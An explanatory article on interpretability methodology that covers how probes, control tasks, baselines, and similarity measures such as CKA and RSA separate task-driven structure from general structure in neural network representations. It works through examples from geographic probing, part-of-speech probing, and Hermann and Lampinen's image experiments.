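# Telling task demands from general structure in learned representations: comparing training tasks and removing supervision

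## Why one trained model is not enough evidence

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. The activations at a given layer form the network's *representation* of the input. They depend on the network's weights, which usually start out random. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The representation is a by-product of training that nobody designs, and researchers study it to find out what the network has learned.

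Researchers often find orderly structure in a trained network's representations. In large language models, for example, the twelve months lie on a circle, and a simple calculation on the activations for a city's name gives its rough latitude and longitude, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues recount in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). Finding such structure in one trained network does not show that the network needed it for its task, or that any capable network would develop it, because several quite different causes could have produced it.

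A *training task* consists of the inputs, the targets the network should produce for them, and the loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the targets. *Supervision* means targets that come from outside the input, such as the label "dog" for a photograph or an animal's true position in a room. *Self-supervised training* takes its targets from the input itself, such as the next word of a sentence or another view of the same image. A *task demand* is information or geometry that a network needs to do well on its training task. *General structure* is structure in the data or the world that networks represent under many different training tasks.

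Researchers usually look for such structure with a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a property from a network's activations while the network's weights stay frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, describes two separate training steps. The original network learns to map an input *x* to an output *y*. The probe then learns to map the activations for *x* to some other property *z*, using a dataset in which the researcher has labelled *z*. The network may never have received those labels, and the procedure does not check whether the network uses *z* to produce *y*.

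### Four places a map can come from

Suppose a network is trained to give the distance between two cities without ever receiving their coordinates. After training, a researcher records its activations for a few thousand cities, fits a linear regression from activations to latitude and longitude on most of them, and tests it on the rest. The predictions are close to the true positions, and plotted together they look like a map of the world. The researcher still has to explain where the map came from. Park (2026) trained small networks on questions of this sort in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*.

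The training task is the most obvious explanation for the map. The distances between all pairs of cities determine their layout, apart from shifting, rotating or mirroring the whole map. About 5,000 cities make more than 12 million pairs, so a network that saw only a fraction of them and still answers correctly for the others must represent something equivalent to positions. On this account the map is a task demand, and a network trained to judge populations would not need to form one.

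But the map may have come from the inputs. A network that receives the cities by name, and starts from word vectors or weights already trained on text, begins with a good deal of geographic information. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much. It used 39,585 places from earlier research arguing that language models contain maps, but replaced the language model with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word tends to appear near. With no network processing the names, a linear probe on these vectors still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position. The language model Llama-2-7B reached 0.87. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles reached 0.79, though they had the advantage that each article identified which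 place was meant.

Karkada and colleagues explain why text should have this property. Static word vectors approximately encode, for each pair of words *i* and *j*, the quantity log(P<sub>ij</sub> / P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>), which compares how often the two words occur together with how often they would by chance. If that quantity depends only on distance when the words are place names, then the main axes of their vectors are sine and cosine waves over the map. The slowest waves rise fairly steadily from one edge to the other, and a linear probe can combine them into a coordinate. The same argument explains the circle of months, because the calendar wraps around. The circle remained even when the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, because many other words follow the seasons and carry the same information. For the distance network, the remedy is to number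 the cities at random, as Park did, so that the inputs contain no geography.

Architecture and starting weights are a third possible cause. A network with random weights scrambles its inputs consistently, and similar inputs tend to stay similar. If the distance network received each city as a dot on an image of the globe, a probe might well recover the map before any training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found effects of this kind in an image network. Probes on the last convolutional layer of the untrained network identified the shape and the texture of simple figures with more than 60% accuracy, against 4.3% by chance. Probes on untrained language models can score even higher. In one test from *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability tools, probes scored 84% on a randomly initialised model and 94% on a trained one.

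When a network with random weights shows structure, it is hard to say how much comes from the architecture and how much passes through from the input. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give some evidence on this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active components out of a very large set, and scored how well a short verbal description of each component predicted where it was active. In many settings, randomised models scored close to trained ones, especially among the larger models. When the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced a word's vector with fresh random noise each time the word appeared, the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that whatever the scores measured came mainly from the inputs. A different measurement did distinguish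 the trained and randomised models. Components from the trained network responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those from randomised networks still responded to only one or a few.

The fourth cause is the analyst's own method. A regression with 256 inputs and only 200 cities to fit can match any coordinates whatever, including shuffled ones, which is why researchers test probes on cities left out of the fit. Leaving items out does not always help, however. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can simply memorise a label for each word. To measure this, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label, fixed wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probes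 on those. The difference between the two accuracies they called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the more flexible one does nearly as well on labels that have nothing to do with grammar. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applies a similar check to geographic probes, reporting how far a probe's error falls below its error on randomly permuted targets.

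A linear probe can also mislead by recovering coordinates that a network doesn't store. On a flat map, a city's squared distance to one landmark minus its squared distance to another is a linear function of its coordinates. So if a network stored only squared distances to three landmarks, not all in a line, a linear probe could recover every position exactly, just as it could from a network that stored coordinates. Park found that representations with similar decoded maps differed a good deal in the directions the probe ignored, and makes the general point that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

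### Comparisons that separate the causes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That seems right as a judgment of the probe, but it doesn't explain how the property got there. It may have come from the text, or the architecture may have carried it through, and selectivity would be high in either case. To narrow down the source, a researcher has to change one factor, keep the others fixed, and look for the structure again.

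| Comparison | What changes | What stays fixed | If the structure survives | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | Random starting weights and order of the data | Architecture, task, probe | It does not depend on one particular run; all four causes remain possible | It was an accident of one run |
| New task | Targets, and often the loss | Inputs, architecture, probe | The original task was not necessary, or both tasks demand the structure | The original task produced it, or the new one suppresses it |
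| Labels removed | Targets from outside give way to targets made from the input | Inputs, architecture, probe | Labels were not necessary; the new targets may demand the same structure | Labels produced it, or the new targets reward discarding it |
| Property made useless | Training data, so that the property cannot help | Architecture, kind of task, probe | The property's usefulness was not necessary; inputs, architecture or probe may suffice | The network formed it because it helped |
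| No training | Weights stay at their random starting values | Inputs, architecture, probe | Inputs, architecture or probe suffice | Some part of training is necessary |
| No network | The probe reads the inputs, or fixed word vectors, directly | Inputs, kind of probe | The inputs or the probe suffice | The network contributes something |
| Shuffled probe targets | The values the probe has to predict | Network, inputs, kind of probe | The probe can produce the result by itself | The result depends on the representation |

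Two of these comparisons serve as baselines for the rest. The *seed baseline* is the similarity between networks that differ only in random initialisation and data order. Two networks trained on different tasks will always differ somewhat, and the difference is evidence about the tasks only if it is larger than the difference caused by changing the seed. The *untrained baseline* is the same architecture with its random starting weights, analysed in the same way as the trained network. It is a stricter standard than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's similar example, a probe on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted with nontrivial accuracy whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number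 of tests removes some false findings of this sort, but results that are well above chance and no higher than a random network's are harder to deal with.

Making a property useless takes more thought than the other changes. Suppose the researcher trains the distance network only on how far apart two cities lie from north to south, so that longitude no longer helps. If the cities have random numbers for names, nothing in training provides information about their longitude, and a sound probe should fail to find it. If they have their ordinary names and the network starts from word vectors, the probe may still find longitude because those vectors already encoded it from text. Researchers call this kind of training data a *control dataset*. Belinkov describes a version for sentences in which every training example has the same value of the property, so knowing the value could not improve the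 network's answers. Probes sometimes predicted the property anyway. High decodability is therefore weak evidence of a task demand, even in a network that performs its task well.

The answers are rarely a clear yes or no. In Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments, training made the feature a network had to classify easier to decode, unless it was already at ceiling. The features it could ignore became harder to decode but stayed above chance, so inputs, architecture and task had all contributed. If a linear probe no longer finds a structure in a network trained on a new task, the network may have failed to learn the task, or may hold the structure in a form the probe cannot read. A structure can also survive a change of task because both tasks require it. Distances and angles both depend on where the cities are, so each task could require a map. A new task is more informative if it does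 not require the structure.

### Training without labels is still training on a task

A self-supervised network trains without labels, but it still has a task, with inputs, targets and a loss, and it does better by representing some things than others. What it represents may therefore reflect that task and not just structure in the data. For example, keeping the colour doesn't help a network match two differently coloured versions of one photograph, but representing which country a city belongs to often helps a network predict the next word.

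The distance network can become self-supervised without any real change to its task. Park writes each question and its answer as a line of text, such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, and trains the network to predict each next character. The target is now part of the input, so by definition there is no supervision, but the network still has to work out the distance to predict the characters after the equals sign. Park's networks all share this next-character objective, yet their representations differ according to which geometric question the lines contain. The training text of language models likewise contains arithmetic, translations and answers to examination questions, and predicting it well requires doing some of each.

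Removing labels tests whether the structure needs them to form, but it cannot show that the structure is free of task demands. To test that, a researcher has to vary the training objective or make the represented property useless for it.

### Two meanings of "general"

People who call a representation general may mean that it recurs under many training tasks, which is the sense of *general structure* used here, or that it is faithful to the world, so that the decoded map is correct. A representation can have either property without the other. A network trained on distances alone might hold an accurate map that networks trained on other tasks lack, and many networks might share a distorted map if they all learned from text with the same distortion.

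Barenholtz shows that a structure can recur across very different systems without being accurate. Static word vectors and language models both place cities roughly where they belong, but most of what they share is a sorting by country. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96. Within countries, every representation he tested ordered places poorly. Llama-2-7B did better than the static word vectors, but the correlation between its predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. He then left out one continent at a time, fitted the probe on the others, and used it to predict the positions of the missing cities. For every representation, the predictions were worse than guessing those cities' average position.

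The probe may be partly responsible for that failure, since a linear fit to four continents may not extend to a fifth even when the network's own layout is accurate. The usual test on randomly chosen held-out cities could not have revealed the failure, because those cities have neighbours in the probe's training set. Comparing more networks would not have revealed it either, because agreement among networks is evidence about whether a structure recurs, while its accuracy has to be checked against the world.

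## How two representations are compared

To compare networks that differ in one factor, a researcher needs some way to say how alike their representations are. Checking that the networks behave alike is not enough, because two networks can give the same output for every input and still have very different activations. The simplest example is a network with one hidden layer and only linear steps:

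y = W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x

The weights W<sub>1</sub> turn the input x into hidden activations h = W<sub>1</sub>x, and the weights W<sub>2</sub> turn those into the output y. Now take any invertible matrix Q, that is, any linear change that another matrix Q<sup>-1</sup> can undo. Replace W<sub>1</sub> with QW<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> with W<sub>2</sub>Q<sup>-1</sup>. The output becomes

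(W<sub>2</sub>Q<sup>-1</sup>)(QW<sub>1</sub>)x = W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x

which is the same as before for every input, but the hidden activations are now Qh instead of h. If Q makes one hidden unit ten times stronger, for example, the second layer makes up for it with an outgoing weight ten times smaller. Even complete knowledge of what the network does therefore leaves its hidden layer undetermined.

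Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights that solves a given task in such a network. The hidden representation can vary even more than the derivation suggests, because it can also carry input information that the task doesn't need, provided the second layer cancels it. They chose weights for which the hidden activations of a set of items formed the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly. They also took a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and altered its activations for 1,024 training images until the table of activations looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same.

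Ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary arrangements of stimuli in the hidden layer. When a linear network solves a task with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, its hidden layer can only be rotated or reflected, so the distances between stimuli are fixed. Braun and colleagues proved that requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights also fixes these distances, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs or to perform well on new data does not. Their digit network, trained from small initial weights, had an orderly layout by class before they altered it. It is therefore reasonable to compare distances in trained networks, but the comparison depends on how the networks were trained as well as on what they learned to do.

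### What each measure ignores

Every measure treats some differences between hidden layers as irrelevant. A linear probe ignores the most. If a probe with weights w predicts a property from h, then a probe with weights wQ<sup>-1</sup> makes exactly the same predictions from Qh. With enough noise-free data, the best linear probe therefore scores the same on both. For a property with categories the score is accuracy, and for a numerical one such as latitude it is usually

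R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

In practice, probes are trained on limited data, often with a penalty on large weights, so a property that the network encodes weakly gets a lower score.

Researchers also use regression to compare two networks directly, by predicting every unit of one from all the units of the other. The result depends on which network is used to predict the other. Braun and colleagues found that a hidden layer carrying a lot of irrelevant information about the input could be a good predictor of one carrying less, even when the two networks computed different functions. Predicting in the opposite direction gave a poor fit even when the networks computed the same function.

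Measures that ignore every invertible linear change have a further problem, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) state as a theorem in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, and the stimuli's activations are linearly independent, any such measure gives the same score whatever the activations are. A regression with 256 inputs can fit any coordinates for 200 cities for the same reason. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that stretching a representation matters, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and because networks trained from different seeds tend to share their high-variance directions. In their view, a similarity score should ignore rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, but should change when some directions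 are stretched more than others.

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, roughly meets that standard. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both networks and, within each network, computes the distance between the activations for every pair of stimuli. These distances form a square table for each network. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once, which gives 4,186 pairs for 92 stimuli. The method comes from neuroscience. Its main attraction, according to the neuroscience review *Representational geometry*, is that nobody has to decide which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other, so a network can be compared with a brain region.

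The researcher has to choose a distance and a correlation. *THINGSvision*, a software toolbox for extracting activations, offers four distances. Rotating or reflecting a representation doesn't change the Euclidean distances within it, and rescaling it doesn't change the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two tables of distances. A rank correlation is also unaffected by any stretching of the distances that keeps them in the same order.

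*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, is a close relative. Let X hold the activations of one network, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and let Y hold those of the other for the same stimuli. First subtract each column's mean, which is the centring. Linear CKA is then

CKA = ‖Y<sup>T</sup>X‖² / (‖X<sup>T</sup>X‖ ‖Y<sup>T</sup>Y‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top line adds up the squared dot products between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. Kornblith and colleagues point out that it also equals the dot product of two tables, XX<sup>T</sup> and YY<sup>T</sup>, which record how similar each pair of stimuli is within each network. CKA is thus a form of RSA that uses dot products in place of distances. It runs from 0 to 1. A later variant, which *RL's Razor* (2025) defines alongside it, counts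 only pairs of stimuli that are near neighbours in both networks.

| Measure | What it compares | Changes to the activations that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy or R² | One network and a labelled property | Any invertible linear change, given enough noise-free data |
| Regression between networks, R² | The units of two networks | Any invertible linear change to the predicting network; rotation, reflection and overall scaling of the predicted one |
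| RSA with Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation | Two tables of distances | Rotation, reflection, overall scaling |
| Linear CKA | Two tables of dot products | Rotation, reflection, overall scaling |

### Four cities and three models

A small example shows how much the results of these measures can differ. Four cities lie at the corners of a square, with east-west position x and north-south position y each equal to +1 or −1. Model A has two hidden units with activations (x, y). Model B has two with activations (x, 0.1y), so it encodes north-south position a tenth as strongly. Model C has a single unit with activation x.

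For model A, X<sup>T</sup>X has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32, or about 5.657. For model B, the diagonal is 4 and 0.04, and the norm is about 4.0002. The product between the two models has 4 and 0.4 on its diagonal, so its squared norm is 16 + 0.16 = 16.16. Dividing this by the product of the two models' norms gives a CKA of about 0.714. The CKA scores for the other pairs are calculated the same way, and the table also includes RSA scores computed from Euclidean distances.

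| Models | Linear CKA | RSA, Pearson correlation | RSA, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.714 | 0.504 | 0.866 |
| A and C | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B and C | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.866 |

By CKA, B is almost identical to C, and the two are equally similar to A to within 0.007. But a linear probe can recover y perfectly from B by multiplying the second unit by ten. An invertible matrix also maps A to B, so output layers can compute the same functions from either. No probe of any kind can recover y from C, and no output layer can use C to compute a function that depends on y, because two cities with the same x have the same activation.

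CKA groups B with C because it weights each direction by its variance, and in B the variance of y is a hundredth of the variance of x. Rank correlation puts B exactly halfway between the other two. It depends only on the order of the distances, so it makes no difference that diagonal neighbours in B are only slightly farther apart than cities on opposite sides (2.01 against 2).

These scores are all correct, because probes and similarity scores measure different things. A probe measures whether a chosen property can be recovered, however faint it is. If every unit had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best guess at y from a single reading of B would be right only about 63% of the time, against more than 99.9% for A, so B would be close to C for practical purposes. A similarity score measures whether the largest differences between stimuli in one network are also the largest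 in the other. The CKA between networks trained on two tasks, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show whether both encode a particular property. Hermann and Lampinen found that in image networks, the features that dominate such scores are often just the easiest to learn.

### High scores for different features

Similarity scores also depend on the stimuli. Suppose a fourth model encodes only y. With all four cities, its CKA with model C is 0, as it should be for two models that have nothing in common. If we keep only the cities in the north-east and south-west corners, x and y always have the same sign, and the CKA becomes 1.

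In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in full-sized image networks. They trained one network normally on photographs in ten categories. They trained others on the photographs with a single pixel added to each, at a position that depended on the category. These networks classified almost perfectly with the pixel and near chance without it, so they were relying almost entirely on the pixel.

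In one version, the researchers chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the normal network. On photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between the normal network and this pixel network was about as high as between two normally trained networks. Other pixel networks, whose positions did not follow the normal network's distances, scored much lower, although they had learned to classify in the same way. Any features the networks shared from earlier training don't explain the difference, because all of them, including the low-scoring ones, started from weights already trained on photographs.

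The researchers repeated the experiment with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. This time the networks that relied on the added mark, now a patch of five by five pixels, started from random weights. When the patch positions followed the distances between categories in the recordings, these networks matched the brain data as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

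One could object that such a convenient pixel would not occur by accident, so in their last experiment the researchers placed the pixels using only the way the categories nest, not the brain data. Pixels for living things were closer to each other than to those for objects, and among living things, pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. This was enough to match recordings from human cortex as well as a normally trained network did, while random positions scored significantly lower. Many real features are nested in the same way. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane, so a network that used only texture and one that used only shape could have similar distance tables.

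These experiments show that two networks can get a high RSA score even when they rely on entirely different features. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show how often this has happened in published comparisons, because the experimenters added the misleading feature themselves. Someone who believes that a representation is just a pattern of similarities might also reply that the pixel network and the normal one do represent the photographs alike, but they would have to accept that this likeness disappears when the pixel is removed.

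Comparisons between networks trained on different tasks work best with stimuli in which the candidate features vary independently, as x and y do across all four cities. To test whether two networks share a representation of shape, a researcher needs some stimuli with the same shape but different textures, and others with the same texture but different shapes. Where that isn't possible, it helps to repeat the comparison on several quite different sets of stimuli.

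### Control tasks for probes

Probes can similarly mislead by scoring well on a property without using anything the network has learned about it. To measure memorisation, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label, an example of what they call a *control task*. They drew the labels from the same 45 parts of speech, in roughly the same proportions as the real ones. A probe can succeed only by identifying each word from its activations and memorising its label, so its accuracy should be no better than chance on words that weren't in its training data.

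Researchers can choose a probe by its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their more flexible probe from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 points to 16.6, while accuracy on real parts of speech fell by 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during the probe's training, did not reliably increase selectivity.

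They also used control tasks to compare representations from ELMo, an early language model with two layers that combine each word with its context. As an untrained baseline, they ran ELMo's word vectors through a network of the same general type with random weights.

| Representation | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on the control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
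| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A part-of-speech probe is barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on a model with random weights. But its control accuracy is lower on the second layer, which shows that individual words are harder to identify from that layer. The probe must therefore be getting more of its score from something other than word identity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is information the layer learned from context, so the small difference in accuracy doesn't mean that training taught the layer nothing about parts of speech.

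That interpretation is plausible, but the same table shows a weakness in the method. Control accuracy varied by more than ten points across the three rows, even though the linear probe was the same in each. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same problem, with control accuracy falling substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily words can be identified from the representation as well as on how flexible the probe is. This makes selectivity better suited to choosing between probes on one network than to ranking networks.

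*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most frequent label for unfamiliar words. Such a task may be too unlike real grammar to be a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a replacement that measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, and does not require researchers to tune the probe for selectivity. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

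A control task also has to suit the data. In a geographic probe, each city usually appears only once, so memorising a random position for one city doesn't help the probe predict positions for held-out cities. A closer equivalent would assign a random position to each country and test the probe on new cities from the same countries. If the probe did well, a good score on real coordinates could come largely from information about which country each city is in.

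### The minimum comparison

To test, for example, whether training on distances and training on angles produce different representations of the same cities, a researcher should use networks with the same architecture, train them on the same cities, and record their activations for the same stimuli. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider layers were more similar across seeds, so a CKA between narrow networks is not directly comparable with one between wide networks.

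A seed baseline requires several networks per task. With five networks for each of two tasks, there are ten pairs within each task to compare with the 25 pairs between tasks. Those 25 pairs are not independent, because each network appears in five of them.

The choice of measure affects the seed baseline too. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks that differed only in their starting weights, and tested whether each layer's closest match in another network was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, every measure they tried did reasonably well. The test is good evidence that CKA can match layers, but it doesn't show that the matched layers encode the same features. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding,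 Denain and Steinhardt report that common measures often disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their seed learn similar representations. Researchers still dispute what the scores mean for large models.

One way to choose a measure is to test candidates on networks whose differences are already known. In *Geometry of Shared Representations*, Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to perform several tasks either one at a time or simultaneously. Theory predicts that the first method should lead to shared representations and the second to separate ones. Their geometric measure and some estimates of dimensionality identified the training method with more than 95% accuracy in every setting, but standard measures such as Euclidean distance and correlation did not.

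The last control is a comparison with untrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on two sets of small photographs, one with ten categories and one with a hundred. The early layers were similar across the two sets and much less similar to those of untrained networks, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the resemblance. But both sets of networks had learned to classify photographs. Their early layers may be alike because any network trained on photographs would develop such layers, or because classification requires them. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing networks that learn different tasks from the same images.

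## The same images trained with different labels

In a 2020 study, Hermann and Lampinen made an early comparison of this kind. They generated images in which shape, colour and texture varied independently, which rarely happens in ordinary photographs. They trained one network to classify the images by shape, another by colour and a third by texture, so only the labels differed between tasks.

Each image in their *Trifeature* set shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours, at a random position and tilt. The set has a hundred versions of every combination, or 100,000 images in total. Their second set, the *Navon* images, is named after a psychologist who studied how people perceive large and small patterns. Each image shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, such as an H built from Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the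 small one as the texture.

They used two standard image-classification architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is much deeper and has shortcuts that carry activations past some of its layers. For the Trifeature tasks, each network learned to distinguish seven values of its target feature. The test images included values of the other features that were missing from training. For example, a network learning colour might have to name the colours of squares, triangles and circles after training on none of those shapes. It therefore could not succeed by memorising combinations of features.

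After training, the researchers froze each network and fitted linear probes for all three features to its upper layers. They did the same for networks with random weights.

### Enhancement and suppression

In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest Trifeature property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. A probe could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet.

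Training then made the target feature easier to decode, which Hermann and Lampinen call enhancement. It made the other features harder to decode, though still above chance, which they call suppression. In a network trained on shape, for example, colour could be decoded before training and became less accessible afterwards. Without the untrained baseline, a researcher might have concluded that the network had also learned colour during training.

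Training also suppressed features that could have helped predict the label. In another experiment, each shape always came with its own colour, so either feature was enough to predict the label. Colour remained almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, but in some layers shape became harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture were paired instead, shape was easier to decode and the network suppressed texture in its last convolutional layer. ResNet-50 favoured the same features. For both pairs, the favoured feature was the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network.

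A feature can therefore predict the label perfectly without being a task demand. When two features carry the same information about the label, the task requires the network to use at least one of them, and the architecture and starting weights help determine which it uses. When the network had to report shape and colour was only partly correlated with shape, training suppressed colour by roughly the same amount at most levels of correlation. Colour was slightly enhanced only when the two matched with a probability of 0.9.

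The researchers then tested whether a network would rely more on an easy feature than on a more predictive one, using strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each string contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard one, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature agreed only 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on the easy one.

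The easy feature was fairly decodable even when it was useless. The hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network used it, and more flexible probes did little better. In this setting, finding the hard feature was therefore much stronger evidence of a task demand than finding the easy one. But even when the hard feature didn't help, a probe could recover a single input from the feature's half of the string about 80% of the time, so the network had kept some of the information needed to compute the feature without computing it.

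### Why suppression is only partial

The linear network from the previous section, y = W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x, shows how training can remove part of an unneeded feature and leave the rest. Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error, and the inputs are whitened, which means that every input direction has the same variance and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. Let Σ be the average of yx<sup>T</sup>, a table of how strongly each target correlates with each input. Gradient descent then changes the first layer in proportion to

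W<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup>(Σ − W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>)

The part in brackets is the correlation between inputs and targets that the network hasn't yet captured. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) calls the same expression the residual input–output correlation and uses it to describe learning in this kind of network.

Now take an input direction u that is uncorrelated with the label, as colour is when the labels are shapes. Since Σu = 0, the hidden layer's response to u, which is W<sub>1</sub>u, changes in proportion to

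−W<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>u

The product W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>u is the effect of u on the output. Because u is unrelated to the label, any such effect is an error, and training reduces it. But the output layer may use only some directions in the hidden layer. The part of W<sub>1</sub>u in the other directions causes no error, so the gradient does not change it.

For example, suppose a network has two hidden units and a single output that uses only the first, so W<sub>2</sub> = (1, 0). If the response to u starts at (0.6, 0.8) and the output weights stay fixed, the first number shrinks towards 0 and the second remains at 0.8. The variance that u contributes to the hidden layer falls from 1 to 0.64. Much more could remain in a wider layer, because seven outputs can use at most seven independent directions at a time.

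In real training the output weights change too, and the output layer can stop using a hidden direction before the first layer has finished removing u from it. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) proves a related result for linear networks of any depth. Each training step multiplies the first-layer weights on an irrelevant input by a factor that is usually slightly below 1. If the later layers stop using a hidden unit, the factor for that unit becomes 1 and its weights on the irrelevant input stop shrinking.

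This explanation has several limits when applied to AlexNet:

- It describes gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. Beneventano and colleagues show that training on small batches can continue to shrink irrelevant weights after the loss has stopped falling. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, also removes the parts that the output doesn't use. Hermann and Lampinen used small batches and a little weight decay, so if this theory carries over, some of what survived might have disappeared with longer training.
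- Real networks are not linear. In the common ReLU networks, each hidden unit is switched off for some inputs, so the output uses different directions for different images. Beneventano and colleagues point out that weights on irrelevant inputs can then grow.
- Pixels are not whitened, and shape and texture are not single directions in pixel space. If u is correlated with a useful direction, what the network learns about the useful direction also changes its response to u.
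- Shrinking a response does not necessarily make it harder to decode, since a linear probe can make up for a change of scale. The lower accuracy in AlexNet must come partly from something else, perhaps from nonlinear layers that discard information or from the variation in position and tilt.

The linear argument therefore explains why a network can fit the labels without erasing everything else, but it can't predict how much of a feature a real network will keep.

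### Rich and lazy learning

How much of an unneeded feature remains after training also depends on the size of the initial weights. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022), a review of work on brains and neural networks, describes two kinds of learning. *Lazy learning* occurs when the initial weights are large. Training then mostly changes the output layer, while the hidden layer stays close to its random start and largely keeps the similarities between inputs. *Rich learning* occurs when the initial weights are small, and it changes the hidden layer substantially, giving it a structure suited to the task.

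They illustrate the difference with a network that received images of a blob in any of five horizontal and five vertical positions. A separate signal indicated whether to report the horizontal or vertical position. After lazy learning, the hidden layer still contained the full five-by-five grid, whereas rich learning compressed whichever position was irrelevant in each context. Smaller starting weights led to greater compression.

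The balance between layers matters as well as their overall size. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training of a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs exactly, for starting weights that satisfy

W<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> − W<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>2</sub> = gI

Here I is the identity matrix and g, which they write as −λ, is a number that is positive when the first layer has the larger weights. Training in very small steps keeps g constant. Their solution implies that when g is zero or more, an input direction ends up contributing a variance of g/2 + √(s² + g²/4) to the hidden layer, where s is the strength of the correlation between that direction and the targets. For an irrelevant direction s is 0, so the variance is g. The table compares this with a relevant direction for which s is 1.

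| Excess size of the first layer, g | Final variance, relevant direction | Final variance, irrelevant direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.10 | 10 |

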